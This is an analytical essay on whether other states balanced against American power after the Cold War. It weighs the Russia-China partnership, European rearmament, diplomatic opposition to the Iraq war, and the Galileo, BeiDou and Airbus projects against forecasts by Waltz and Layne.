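A balancing coalition would need at least one major power besides China, and Russia is the obvious partner. The two countries' 2001 friendship treaty commits them to consult at once if either believes it faces a threat of aggression, but neither has to fight for the other. In February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they declared that their friendship had "no limits". In a joint statement the following year, they said their relationship was not a military alliance of the Cold War kind.

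China's help has nevertheless mattered. China has bought Russian oil and gas that Europe no longer wanted, and Chinese companies have sold Russia electronics, drone parts and machine tools. In April 2024 Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said that China supplied about 70 percent of Russia's imported machine tools and 90 percent of its imported microelectronics. China denies arming either side. Russia has sold China advanced fighters and air-defence missiles and has helped it build a system for detecting missile launches. The two countries' air forces also fly joint bomber patrols.

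Much of this cooperation is still commercial. SIPRI notes that getting around Western sanctions has raised Russia's procurement costs, partly because its new suppliers charge more. Those higher prices are not a sign of sacrifice, though allies fighting for a common cause sometimes overcharge each other too. China has not sent troops to Ukraine or recognised Russia's annexation of Crimea, and Russia has not promised to fight over Taiwan.

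North Korea has made a firmer commitment to Russia. In a 2024 treaty, each country promised the other military help if attacked, and North Korea then sent thousands of soldiers to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region.

Scholars use the word "alignment" too loosely for it to show how close Russia and China are. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, counts more than 30 interpretations of it in the literature. What each country gives up for the other is a better guide. Since 2001 China has accepted some harm for Russia's sake, including Western sanctions on Chinese companies and worse relations with Europe, but it has not accepted the risk of war.

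China and Russia both have good reasons to stop short of a defence pact, which could drag China into a European war in which it has little at stake, and Russia into a Pacific one. The present arrangement gives China cheap energy and a quiet northern border, and it keeps some American attention on Europe. It is partly balancing, since both want to weaken the American position, but it adds much less to their combined strength than an alliance would.

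### European rearmament

Military spending in Europe, including Russia and Ukraine, doubled between 2016 and 2025 to $864 billion. In central and western Europe, which excludes both countries, it rose by 81 percent to $580 billion. Germany made the most important change in 2025, when it exempted military spending above 1 percent of GDP from its constitutional limit on borrowing. It has pledged to spend 3.5 percent of GDP on its military by 2029.

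SIPRI attributes the increase mainly to the war in Ukraine and uncertainty about American security guarantees. The war seems to matter more. Poland spends 4.5 percent of its GDP on defence, Latvia 3.6 percent and Norway 3.3 percent, and all three border Russia. Italy and France, which are farther away, spend 1.9 and 2.0 percent. The timing also supports this, because Germany's defence budget began its run of double-digit growth in 2023, when the United States was still Ukraine's largest supplier of weapons.

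Doubt about the United States has since added to the pressure. On the night he won the German election in February 2025, Friedrich Merz said that Europe had to achieve independence from the United States step by step. Washington committed no new aid to Ukraine that year, but Ukraine received a record $52.2 billion in budget support from its partners.

Some of the increase, though, came from allies doing what the United States asked. President Donald Trump had long demanded that they spend more, and in June 2025 NATO's members agreed to aim for 5 percent of GDP by 2035, including 1.5 percent for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure. Spain and Belgium, both far from Russia, raised their military spending in 2025 by 50 percent and 59 percent respectively, which brought each close to the target of 2 percent of GDP that NATO set in 2014.

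No one can divide the spending neatly between these motives, because the same air-defence battery protects a country from Russia whether or not the Americans come to help. The two fears also depend on each other. An unreliable United States would give most Europeans little reason to rearm if Russia posed no danger, but with Russia at war, it means they have to spend more.

Waltz and Layne expected Europeans to arm because the United States was too strong and might abuse its position, but most are arming because it might leave Europe. Denmark is a partial exception, since Trump has said he wants to acquire Greenland, part of the Danish kingdom. Danish military spending rose by 46 percent in 2025, but Denmark is also one of Ukraine's most generous supporters, so even there Russia probably explains most of the rise.

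### The forecasts against the record

| Forecast | What had happened by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unipolarity gives way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010 (Layne) | No state or coalition came close to American military power in that decade | Wrong |
| Japan becomes a nuclear-armed great power (both) and a rival of the United States (Layne) | Japan has no nuclear weapons, remains an American ally and is arming against China and North Korea | Wrong |
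| Germany becomes a great power with nuclear weapons (Layne) | Germany has no nuclear weapons, spent 1.1 percent of GDP on defence in 2016 and has since rearmed against Russia | Wrong |
| Germany or a West European state may become a great power by 2013 (Waltz) | European armies remain national, and most still depend on American support | Wrong on the date and unfulfilled since |
| China becomes a great power (Waltz) | China is the second-largest military spender and can threaten American forces in the western Pacific | Right |
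| Other states, alone or together, bring American power into balance (Waltz) | China has narrowed the gap, mostly near its own coast; Russia and China have no defence pact | Partly right about China, wrong so far about a coalition |

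## Did states resist by diplomacy and by building independent forces?

Other states may have resisted American primacy by easier and safer means than forming a coalition, so the absence of a coalition does not prove that they accepted American primacy. Pape and Paul made this argument in 2005, two years after the United States invaded Iraq against the wishes of several of its allies.

Pape thought the major powers were already in the early stages of balancing. They did not challenge American military superiority but tried to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies. He warned that this could grow into hard balancing if President George W. Bush kept up his policy of preventive war, which means attacking a state before it becomes dangerous.

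Paul explained that a state would choose such indirect methods because it worries about how the leader uses its power but does not fear for its own sovereignty. It also relies on the leader for trade and security that no other state could easily supply. And the leader has no easy way to retaliate as long as the state avoids military measures.

According to Paul, the main tool is a veto in the United Nations Security Council. Blocking approval for a war makes it look illegitimate, both abroad and to American voters. Other governments then hesitate to send troops for the occupation, so the United States has to carry more of the burden itself.

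### The opposition to the Iraq war

Iraq was the main case of diplomatic resistance. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which warned Iraq of "serious consequences" if it failed to disarm but did not explicitly threaten force. In February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution, declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. France, Germany and Russia announced on 5 March that they would not let any resolution authorising war pass, and China took the same position the next day. France and Germany had also held up NATO's plans to help defend Turkey, though they eventually gave way. Turkey refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory.

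The United States invaded anyway and toppled Saddam Hussein's government within three weeks. Paul concedes that the diplomacy did not stop the war, but he credits it with making the war less legitimate and discouraging other governments from sending peacekeepers. The lack of those peacekeepers is his best evidence that the opposition burdened the United States. He also counts the resolution of June 2004, which returned some sovereignty to an Iraqi government, as a partial victory. Paul expected Washington to hesitate before trying the same thing in Iran, but he attributed that largely to the Iraqi insurgency, which the diplomacy had not caused.

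Brooks and Wohlforth examined why each government had opposed the war, and found little sign that fear of American power moved any of them.

In Germany, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was heading for defeat in the 2002 election, with a poor economic record and an alienated left wing. U.S. Vice President Dick Cheney then called for preventive war against Iraq, in a speech that one of Schröder's campaign staff described as "the miracle". Schröder relaunched his campaign on opposition to the war and won. He refused to support an invasion even if the Security Council approved it. That makes sense as a way to win pacifist votes, but a government that hoped to restrain the United States through the Council would hardly have announced in advance that it would ignore the Council's decision.

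Turkey's refusal was close to an accident. The government had decided to help, and the prime minister's party leadership had negotiated terms for American access and asked parliament to approve them. More members voted for the measure than against it, but 19 abstained, and Turkish rules required a majority of everyone present, so it fell three votes short. According to news reports at the time, some members may not have understood the rule. The vote did reflect real opposition, because many Turks remembered the Gulf War of 1991 as an economic disaster and feared that another war would encourage Kurdish separatism.

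Russia had money at stake in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had offered the oil company Lukoil a contract worth about $12 billion, and Iraq owed the Russian state about $8 billion. President Vladimir Putin did not commit until France and Germany agreed to lead the opposition, so Russia risked little by joining them. Russia went on sharing intelligence with the United States throughout the crisis. Condoleezza Rice, then Bush's national security adviser, proposed to "punish France, ignore Germany, and forgive Russia".

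France is the hardest case for the sceptics, because President Jacques Chirac spoke openly of a multipolar world and French diplomats led the campaign at the United Nations. Yet France had prepared to take part in the Iraq war, readying an aircraft carrier and discussing sending 15,000 troops. When Chirac learned in January 2003 that Bush would invade whatever the weapons inspectors found, he offered to voice France's disapproval and otherwise stand aside if the Americans did not ask for a second resolution. Bush declined because the British prime minister, Tony Blair, needed a second vote for domestic reasons. If France had mainly wanted to deny the United States legitimacy, it would have welcomed that vote instead of trying to avoid it.

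Brooks and Wohlforth also looked at Russia's partnerships in Asia, its dealings with Iran and the European Union's defence policy. They concluded that soft balancing played no discernible role in any of the cases. Russia, for example, was building a nuclear reactor for Iran. The deal was worth up to $1 billion to Russia's atomic industry, which had little work at home. After evidence of Iran's weapons-related programmes emerged in 2002 and 2003, Russia pressed Iran to accept stricter inspections, as one would expect from a supplier that wanted to keep its customer but not help it build a bomb.

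### Balancing or bargaining?

Brooks and Wohlforth disagree with Paul partly because they define balancing differently. They count only what a state does to protect itself from a direct threat, whereas Paul thinks states choose soft balancing when they do not feel directly threatened. Their finding that nobody feared an American attack therefore does not count against his theory. But if soft balancing does not require such fear, it is difficult to distinguish from hard bargaining by governments that dislike a policy.

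The states that opposed the invasion of Iraq mostly did not resist American policy on other matters, and France and Germany were trying to repair relations with Washington within two years. That record is a better guide to their motives than asking whether France or Russia would have behaved differently had the United States been weaker. A much weaker United States could not have invaded Iraq, so there would have been nothing to oppose.

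Brooks and Wohlforth suggest another way to tell the two motives apart. Governments that seek more capability because American power threatens them should seek less when the United States grows weaker or withdraws, but those that want a bigger say in how to deal with common problems would have no reason to stop. By that test, Europe's recent rearmament is not balancing against the United States, because Europeans are rearming partly out of fear that the United States will withdraw.

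They also point out that such friction was ordinary during the Cold War. In the decade after 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of gold from the American Treasury, and the main European allies gave no help in Vietnam. Nobody mistook these allies for America's geopolitical rivals, because the Soviet Union was a clear example of one.

The best evidence that soft balancing can work comes from long before unipolarity. Between 1898 and 1936, when the United States frequently intervened in Latin America, governments there campaigned for an international norm against military intervention. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) credits them with a major change in American policy that lasted from the 1930s into the 1950s. If that is right, the campaign meets even Brooks and Wohlforth's conditions, since these governments faced a direct threat and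 reduced it. Nothing comparable followed the Iraq war, perhaps because France and Russia had less to fear.

Scholars now apply the idea of soft balancing well beyond the United States. *Soft balancing in the regions* (Paul, He and Wivel, 2025) describes studies of Philippine policy towards China and of Turkish attempts to obstruct coordination between the European Union and NATO. It distinguishes soft balancing from everyday friction by requiring a concerted effort, through institutions or economic statecraft, to blunt and delegitimise a threatening policy. But it acknowledges that supporters of the idea still disagree about what counts, and that many use the term without defining it. The idea may be useful to students of diplomacy, but it is so broad that an example of it is weak evidence about unipolarity.

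The BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) offer a more recent possible case of balancing. In 2014 they jointly opposed Western sanctions on Russia over its annexation of Crimea. *Book review: World Out of Balance* (Stuenkel 2015) uses this against Brooks and Wohlforth, who had argued in a 2008 book that American power made even soft balancing too great a sacrifice. Brazil normally insists on respect for sovereignty, and Stuenkel thinks it sacrificed that principle partly to constrain the United States. The declaration did little to reduce American power, however.

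Donald Trump's second term has produced further disputes of this kind. In July 2025 the BRICS leaders criticised unilateral tariffs in a joint declaration that did not name the United States. The following month Washington raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, partly because India was buying Russian oil. Prime Minister Narendra Modi then made his first visit to China in seven years. The declaration fits the 2025 definition because it was a concerted attempt to delegitimise American policy, but its signatories gave up little by signing it. Modi's visit is weaker evidence, because India and China had begun to mend relations in 2024 after an agreement on border patrols. In both cases the grievance was over trade, and a change in American tariffs might have removed it.

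### Leash-slipping

Diplomacy does not reduce the leader's military advantage, but leash-slipping, which Layne added to the debate, eventually could. In leash-slipping, states build military forces to become more independent of the leader. Layne argues that these forces also serve as insurance in case a protector turns predatory. If enough states gained that independence, they would become new poles and end unipolarity.

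Britain's attempt to create a "third force" after 1945 grew out of resentment at its junior place in the wartime alliance. In May 1945 Sir Orme Sargent, a senior Foreign Office official, complained that the Americans in particular now regarded Britain as a secondary power. Another official later feared that the West Europeans would become "pygmies between two giants". These men were worried about dependence, as the theory requires, but also about the Soviet Union. Layne also acknowledges an older interpretation, in which Bevin mainly wanted to draw the United States into a lasting military commitment to Western Europe. When Britain helped to found NATO in 1949, Bevin may have been getting what he had wanted all along, or accepting an alternative after the third force had failed.

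President Charles de Gaulle's France is a much clearer case. De Gaulle believed that overwhelming power drove the United States "automatically" to extend its influence, though he did not expect an American invasion. In the early 1960s he set out to build an independent nuclear force, an alliance with West Germany and a common West European defence policy. President John Kennedy worried that if Europeans had their own nuclear weapons, the United States might be "on the outside looking in". His administration pressed France hard to give up its nuclear programme, but France built its force anyway. The administration had more success with West Germany, which it forced to choose between France and the United States. The Franco-German treaty of 1963 lost most of its military significance, and de Gaulle did not get the European bloc he had wanted.

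Layne's third case is the defence policy that the European Union adopted in 1999. It centred on a rapid reaction force of 60,000 soldiers, which Chirac and others described as the embryo of a European army with its own headquarters and planning staff. The Clinton administration responded that the policy must not diminish NATO's role, duplicate its capabilities or discriminate against NATO members outside the Union, conditions known as the "Three D's". William Cohen, the American defence secretary, warned that an independent European force would make NATO a "relic of the past".

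The dispute flared up again in April 2003, as the invasion of Iraq was ending, when France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg met to plan a separate military headquarters. Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador to NATO, called this "one of the greatest dangers to the transatlantic relationship". Layne takes such reactions as a sign of how much American primacy depended on controlling European defence. These reactions are good evidence of what Washington feared, but much weaker evidence of what the Europeans intended.

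Brooks and Wohlforth attribute the policy to European governments' fear, after the Balkan wars of the 1990s, that they could no longer count on the United States to deal with crises that mattered little to it. Britain, whose support was essential, wanted stronger European forces to keep the alliance healthy. The planned force was also better suited to peacekeeping than to competing with the American military, and European defence spending was falling at the time. Chirac probably did want a counterweight to the United States, but he needed partners, and most of them had other aims.

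The European Union never assembled the force as planned. By 2005 it had turned to "battle groups" of 1,500 soldiers, made up of national units, which it could use only if its members agreed unanimously. The battle groups became fully available in 2007, but it did not send one into a crisis in the next fifteen years. In 2022 it set a new target of up to 5,000 troops, a twelfth of the original number.

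Two of Layne's three cases date from when the Soviet Union was also a superpower. Layne answers that the United States already dominated the non-Soviet world, and that de Gaulle himself thought the world had become unipolar after the Cuban missile crisis. The cases show that allies can resist a dominant protector, but they cannot show that unipolarity provokes resistance, since the same resistance appeared without it.

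The timing also fits Layne's argument poorly. France built a nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the whole European Union failed to assemble 60,000 soldiers, even though Western Europe then needed American protection less and should have found it easier to break away.

### Growth before arms

Layne also mentions economic prebalancing, in which a state closes the economic and technological gap with the leader before arming against it. A state that arms too early may provoke the leader before it can defend itself. Economic growth attracts less hostility and can pay for weapons later.

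Layne attributed this strategy to China in a footnote to his 2006 article, citing its talk of a "peaceful rise". China's growth did later pay for the missiles that now threaten American ships, which gives the idea some support. But almost every poor country tries to grow. China's market reforms began in 1978, when it was siding with the United States against the Soviet Union, so fear of a unipole cannot have inspired them.

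China has spent roughly the same share of its income on arms for a decade, even as the gap with the United States narrowed. A rising share would have made prebalancing easier to recognise. Another sign would be China accepting slower growth or higher costs to free itself from American technology, but that can only be judged industry by industry, in fields such as satellite navigation and aircraft.

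## Were Galileo, BeiDou and Airbus attempts to balance American power?

The European Union (EU) and China have each spent something like $10 billion on their own satellite navigation systems, Galileo and BeiDou, even though anyone with a receiver can use the American military's Global Positioning System (GPS) for free. This suggests that they will pay to avoid depending on American technology. European governments had earlier paid to develop a rival to American airliners, and Airbus now delivers more airliners than Boeing does.

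Each project entered a field that Americans had dominated. To count as balancing, it would also have to be aimed at American power, reduce that power, and exist because of it.

### Why GPS mattered

GPS has at least 24 satellites, each of which continuously broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver calculates its distance from a satellite from how long the signal took to arrive. A signal that has travelled for 70 milliseconds at the speed of light has come about 21,000 kilometres. With a perfect clock, the receiver would need only three satellites to find its position. Its clock is cheap and inaccurate, so it uses a fourth satellite and solves for its clock error along with its latitude, longitude and height. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

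The Gulf War of 1991 showed how useful GPS could be to an army, and by 1996 the United States was building receivers into almost every major weapon. Civilians came to depend on it too, partly because telephone networks and banks use its signals to keep time. *Galileo* (Gleason 2009), a dissertation on why Europeans wanted their own system, cites a Dutch estimate that two days without GPS would cost European transport alone €220 million.

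The United States also decided how well GPS worked for everyone else. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. In December 2004 President Bush signed a policy that, according to *US to shut down GPS in crisis* (2004), told the Pentagon to plan for shutting off civilian signals in certain emergencies. *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis, 2004) put the likelihood of Washington doing this to Europe at nil. Lewis was probably right that Washington would not target Europe on purpose. But each satellite covers more than a third of the Earth, so shutting off its civilian signal to hurt an enemy would also hurt any allies within range.

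### Galileo

The EU began defining the Galileo system in 1999. The British and German transport ministers then delayed its development, estimated to cost €3.4 billion, for over a year because they wanted assurances that private investors would share the cost.

On 1 December 2001, days before the transport ministers were due to meet, the American deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to warn of "security ramifications for future NATO operations" (AFP 2001). He was concerned that if an enemy used Galileo, the United States could not jam it without also jamming its own military signal. Galileo's designers planned an encrypted signal for governments and security services in the same band as the M-code, a new GPS signal for the American military. Navigation signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a transmitter on the same frequency can drown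 them out, so jamming one would jam both. Some Americans suspected that the Europeans intended this.

The letter seems to have backfired. The European Commission called it an "unjustified US action" in a note that Times Higher Education published as *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*. President Chirac warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up such projects, according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*. European heads of government and senior officers pressed the transport ministers, who approved development in March 2002. American pressure probably helped Galileo more than the sales forecasts did.

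A deliberate overlap between the signals would have been the best evidence of balancing, because it would have limited what American forces could do. But in an agreement of June 2004, the EU moved its encrypted signal away from the M-code, which allowed the United States to jam the European signal and keep using its own. Gleason points out that the EU also lost a possible means of influencing American policy on GPS. In exchange, the United States accepted Galileo as an independent system and agreed to a common design for civilian signals. Each side also promised to consult the other before making any navigation system compulsory, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement*. If the EU had wanted to constrain the American military, it would have kept the overlap or at least demanded far more for giving it up.

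The European officials who negotiated China's part in Galileo were mainly looking for ways to pay for the system without more public money, and Gleason found no evidence that any defence ministry had a say. The partnership looks more like balancing at first, because two major powers were building an alternative to an American military system in the year of the Iraq war. China signed the cooperation agreement with the EU in October 2003, and press reports said that it was interested in the encrypted signal. By 2006 the EU was worried about China's own navigation satellites, and at the end of that year it used a change in Galileo's management as an excuse to drop the cooperation.

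The private investors never came, since there was little money in selling a service that GPS gave away. In November 2007 the EU decided to pay for the whole system itself. Gleason concludes that commercial and cooperative motives mattered most in the 1999 and 2004 decisions, and power and security in the 2002 and 2007 decisions. He admits that this weighing is subjective, and his security category is very broad. The events that he thinks alarmed Europeans in 2007 include China's destruction of a satellite in a weapons test and Russian threats to energy supplies, neither of which is a reason to balance against the United States.

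Galileo had cost about €10 billion by the time it opened for general use in December 2016. Inside GNSS's *Europe's Space and Defense Awakening* calls it the world's most accurate satellite navigation system. Since 2023, a free service has let suitable receivers fix their position to within about 20 centimetres. European armed forces can use Galileo's encrypted signal, though they still rely heavily on GPS. Europe has also depended on the United States for launches. In 2024 it paid the American company SpaceX to launch four Galileo satellites because the European rocket Ariane 6 was behind schedule. CSIS's *Strategic Ambition vs Structural Dependency* puts the delay at five years.

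The United States lost some leverage over Europe but hardly any military advantage, and GPS improved. Lewis thinks Washington stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal years earlier than planned partly because of Galileo. An American colleague later told a European involved in Galileo that it "was the best investment in GPS", according to Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*.

Galileo was meant mainly to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States. That puts it close to leash-slipping, although civilians run it and Layne does not include it among his cases. American power explains only part of the project. *GALILEO governance as a laboratory of European space policy* (2021), from the Belgian peace research institute GRIP, describes it as first and foremost a major industrial programme. Governments wanted the contracts and a share of a growing market, and they might have wanted them just as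 much if GPS had belonged to a weaker ally.

### BeiDou

Accounts of BeiDou's origins often start with a humiliation during the Taiwan crisis of March 1996. According to Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, China fired three missiles. The first hit its target, but the Chinese military lost track of the other two, supposedly because the United States had cut off GPS.

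The evidence for this is poor. It comes from one retired officer, whom Chan does not name, speaking about thirteen years after the event. The article also wrongly blames the crisis on a proposal for "state-to-state" relations that Taiwan's president did not make until 1999. Later writers have nevertheless given the story more authority. The Diplomat (2020) attributes the claim to China as a whole, and the Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou and Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation* reports one lost missile instead of two. If the United States had switched off the signal, ships and airliners across the western Pacific would have lost it too, and none of these accounts mentions that. Either a jammer near the target or an ordinary fault could explain the failure.

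The dates are an even bigger problem for the story, because China began work on BeiDou in 1994, and a Chinese engineer had proposed a two-satellite system as early as 1983. The events of 1996 may have added urgency, but they cannot have started the programme. An incident in 1993 fits better. The United States suspected a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and the ship spent 24 days stranded in the Indian Ocean. China accused the Americans of jamming the ship's GPS. That accusation is no better established than the story of the missiles, but China's leaders did not need either incident to see the danger of relying on GPS. The Gulf War had shown how much modern weapons depended on it, and Chinese officers have often said that Washington could deny them access.

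China built BeiDou in three generations. The first, which began with two satellites in 2000, covered only China and its surroundings. A user's device had to send a signal through the satellites to a ground station, which calculated the position and returned it. This was slow and revealed the user's presence, but it also let users send short messages, a feature BeiDou still has. The second generation served the Asia-Pacific region from 2012. China completed the third, which covers the whole world, in June 2020.

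Unlike Galileo, BeiDou is under military control. It gives Chinese ships, aircraft and missiles, including those built to keep American carriers away from Taiwan, a signal that the United States cannot switch off. American forces could still try to jam or fake it. In March 2026, after reports that Iran might be using BeiDou to aim at American and Israeli targets, a military analyst claimed that BeiDou's military signal was "essentially unjammable". Todd Humphreys, an American navigation specialist, doubted this in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Fact-Checking Misleading Claim that China's BeiDou is "Unjammable"* (2026). He would not be surprised if Iranian drones and missiles used BeiDou, but would be more surprised if Iran had obtained the codes for the military signal.

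China also promotes BeiDou abroad. Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden (2023) warn in *China's BeiDou* that states which come to rely on it may become more vulnerable to pressure or surveillance from Beijing. It is hard to tell how many states depend on it, because most new phones receive GPS, Galileo and BeiDou at once. A country can have many BeiDou receivers and still lose very little if China switches the system off.

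BeiDou is a much stronger case of balancing than Galileo. Chinese officers named the United States as the reason for it, and the system removed a means of crippling Chinese weapons at the start of a war. But China might have built BeiDou even if the United States had been weaker, because the system has obvious commercial uses and a country with long-range missiles has reason to distrust any foreign signal. China's decision to join Galileo could suggest that it mainly objected to depending on Americans. Lewis offers a less flattering explanation, that China has often joined foreign space projects to learn how to build its own.

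### Airbus

France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970. American companies then made most of the airliners outside the Soviet bloc, and no European country had a home market large enough to compete with them alone. European governments worried about an American monopoly, as they later did with GPS, but they also wanted to create jobs, increase exports and keep their aircraft factories open. They cannot have been responding to unipolarity, because the Soviet Union lasted until 1991.

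Airbus has been a commercial success, delivering 793 airliners in 2025 to Boeing's 600, but it has not made Europe independent of American technology. Its best-selling model, the A320neo, uses engines from either Pratt & Whitney, an American company, or a joint venture between General Electric and the French firm Safran. The US government could stop production by blocking exports of American engine parts.

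Airbus's long dispute with Boeing has been about money. Airbus says a 1992 agreement let European governments lend it up to 33 percent of the development costs of a new aircraft, and also limited American support for Boeing. The United States withdrew from the agreement in October 2004, and each side then brought a case against the other at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019 and European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods in 2020. In June 2021 both sides suspended the tariffs for five years and said they would work together against state-backed aircraft makers elsewhere, which Blenkinsop notes meant China. It would be strange for Europe to promise this if Airbus were meant to balance American power.

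The truce now has no end date, but the dispute isn't quite over. Hepher and Shepardson report in *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus* that in July 2026 Boeing asked the American government to press the EU over €3 billion in European Investment Bank loans to Airbus. The bank called the loans normal lending.

European governments are unlikely to have supported Airbus as a way of catching up with the American military, because they cut their forces in the 1990s, while Airbus was thriving, and did not buy the weapons that catching up would have required. Airbus still arguably has strategic value, since it also builds military transports and tankers, and its airliner sales help keep its engineers employed.

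### Why the projects succeeded where coalitions did not form

A navigation system can be useful even if its owner is less powerful than the United States. About 24 satellites can cover the world, and adding many more improves the service only slightly. A military coalition, by contrast, is useful only if it is strong enough to face the United States, and its members run risks while they are still too weak.

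European governments could also divide the costs of their projects, and each could expect contracts in return. Britain lost this advantage after it voted to leave the EU. Shut out of the secure parts of Galileo's development, it considered building its own system for £3–5 billion, then dropped the idea in 2020. But sharing also led to disputes. Between 2005 and 2007, member states argued so fiercely over Galileo's contracts that the project nearly collapsed. China avoided these arguments by paying for BeiDou alone.

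Civilian uses helped Airbus and Galileo in different ways. Airbus earns money from airlines, so it does not depend on a defence budget. Galileo has never paid for itself, but its civilian purpose won it votes. Gleason thinks EU governments probably could not have agreed to start the project in 1999 if its main purpose had been security or prestige.

The risk of reprisal was low as well. American officials tried to talk the Europeans out of Galileo, but by 2003 they had accepted that they could not stop it. The tariffs over Airbus were a nuisance for cheese and wine makers, but they covered less than 2 percent of American imports from the EU. Forming a European army outside NATO would have carried a far more serious risk, because its members could have lost American protection.

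The United States tolerated Galileo partly because the Europeans agreed to move the one signal that threatened American forces. China was able to complete BeiDou, a more threatening system, but unlike the Europeans, it had no alliance with the United States to lose.

The EU is now trying again with IRIS², a network of about 290 communications satellites that it hopes to have in service around 2030. The contract, signed in December 2024, put the cost at €10.6 billion, with private companies paying roughly two-fifths. The network is mainly meant to give governments secure communications that don't depend on foreign companies such as SpaceX, whose Starlink network became vital to Ukraine's army after 2022. Inside GNSS links the EU's search for self-reliance to Russian aggression and doubts about American support. These motives, like those behind Europe's rearmament, have little to do with fear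 of American power.

IRIS² also faces a problem of scale that Galileo did not, because the capacity of a communications network grows with the number of satellites. Starlink had more than 9,000 in orbit by the end of 2025. IRIS² may be large enough for diplomats and military headquarters, but it could not replace Starlink for an army that has a terminal in every unit.

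## Was the American lead too large to balance against?

Governments that funded navigation satellites and airliners never funded armed forces to match America's. Perhaps nothing they could afford would have come close. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful, rejecting the common view that it was bound to be short and dangerous. *Unrest Assured* notes that he used "stability" for both claims, but only durability matters here. He thought American withdrawal from world affairs threatened unipolarity more than any foreign rival did.

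In a chapter of *America Unrivaled*, Wohlforth argued that once the strongest state holds more than a certain share of power, balancing against it becomes so burdensome that other states stop trying. Beyond that threshold, a growing lead makes balancing less likely, which is the opposite of what Waltz and Layne expected. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Brooks and Wohlforth developed this into a probabilistic argument, in which a coalition against the United States is possible but very unlikely. They left out nuclear weapons, democracy and trade to show that the size of the lead would have been enough on its own to prevent balancing.

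### Counting the members of a coalition

Suppose that all the power in the world comes to 100 units. If the leader has 40 and four other states have 15 each, it takes three of them to outweigh the leader, by 45 to 40, and the fourth isn't needed. If the leader has between about 43 and 50 units and the other four split the rest equally, they can outweigh it only if all four join. If the leader has 50 units and the others have 12.5 each, all four together only match it.

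A small change in the leader's share can therefore greatly change a coalition's prospects. Suppose each of the four states has a 70 percent chance of joining, whatever the others do. The chance that at least three join is about 65 percent, but the chance that all four do is only 24 percent. Coalitions also waste some of their strength on quarrels over command and strategy. If three partners with 45 units lose a tenth this way, they have 40.5 left, barely more than the leader. And if the fourth state sides with the leader, the coalition trails 55 to 45.

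The American lead in 2006 was larger than in either version of the example, at least in military spending. Brooks and Wohlforth compared seven major powers: the United States, China, Japan, Germany, Russia, France and Britain. The American share of their combined military spending had risen from 47 percent in 1991 to 66 percent, so the other six together spent about half as much as the United States.

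The six could have spent more, because they produced 54 percent of the group's economic output. But a coalition would have needed nearly all of them to outproduce the United States. By Brooks and Wohlforth's figures, it could have done so without Russia or (just barely) without France, but not without both. It would also have needed China, Japan, Germany and Britain, all of which except China were American allies.

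The European Union was the only other economy large and rich enough to support armed forces on the American scale, but to build them its members would have had to give up their national vetoes and much of their sovereignty. States are supposed to balance to keep their independence, so giving up sovereignty to do it would have worked against that purpose.

The American lead over the same six countries has since shrunk. By SIPRI's figures, the United States accounted for about 53 percent of the seven countries' military spending in 2025. After adjusting for lower prices in China and Russia, the six together may already have matched American spending that year, although the United States still has the equipment and experience it built up in earlier decades. The lead is no longer large enough to rule out a coalition of all six. However, four of them are still American allies, and the size of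 the lead does not explain why.

### Why nobody goes first

A coalition that restrained the leader would benefit every state, including those that contributed nothing, so each has a reason to free ride on the others. In the example, when the leader has 40 units, each of the four states would like to be the one that stays out. At 45 units none of them can, because the coalition needs all four, but the leader then has to buy off or frighten only one member to break it. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that Washington had ample opportunity to do this, since several likely members already benefited from an American alliance that they could lose.

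The state that starts a coalition takes the greatest risk. It takes on the burden at once for a benefit that may arrive decades later, and it faces the leader alone until others join. China experienced some of this in the early 1990s, when its growing power and territorial claims led to talk of a "China threat" in Washington and worried governments in Southeast Asia. The United States then strengthened its alliances with Japan and Australia. Avery Goldstein, an American specialist on Chinese strategy whom Brooks and Wohlforth quote, thinks that China's leaders recognised how weak they were and decided to avoid any direct challenge. But China kept building missiles to use against American ships, so the risk of reprisal seems to have discouraged an open challenge more than arming.

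A balancing coalition also needs a leader. NATO held together during the Cold War partly because the United States was strong enough to settle disputes over strategy and to tolerate allies that did less than their share. NATO also faced an opponent that was formidable mainly on land. In 2008, a coalition against the United States would have had no obvious leader and would have faced a state that was ahead in nearly everything. China could lead one now, but its strength also alarms Japan and India, whose help it would need.

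These obstacles explain the missing coalition only if states would otherwise have wanted one. Brooks and Wohlforth think that Russia and China would have. They cite Victorian Britain, which other powers tried to counter even though it seldom threatened their survival. Their claim is plausible for Russia and China, but less so for Germany and Japan. A government that feared American power but could not match it would at least have kept its own forces in good order. For most of this period, Germany instead spent little and let its army run down, as a country would if it saw nothing to counter.

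### Stopping a leader and unseating one

From the seventeenth century until 1991, European balancing targeted states that were trying to become dominant. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore argue that we can learn little from it about a state that is already dominant. Other countries' habits and commitments favor such a state. Many governments had designed their armies and arms industries on the assumption that the United States would lead, and reversing those choices would have been slow and expensive. Layne came to accept that an established leader is harder to balance against than a rising one.

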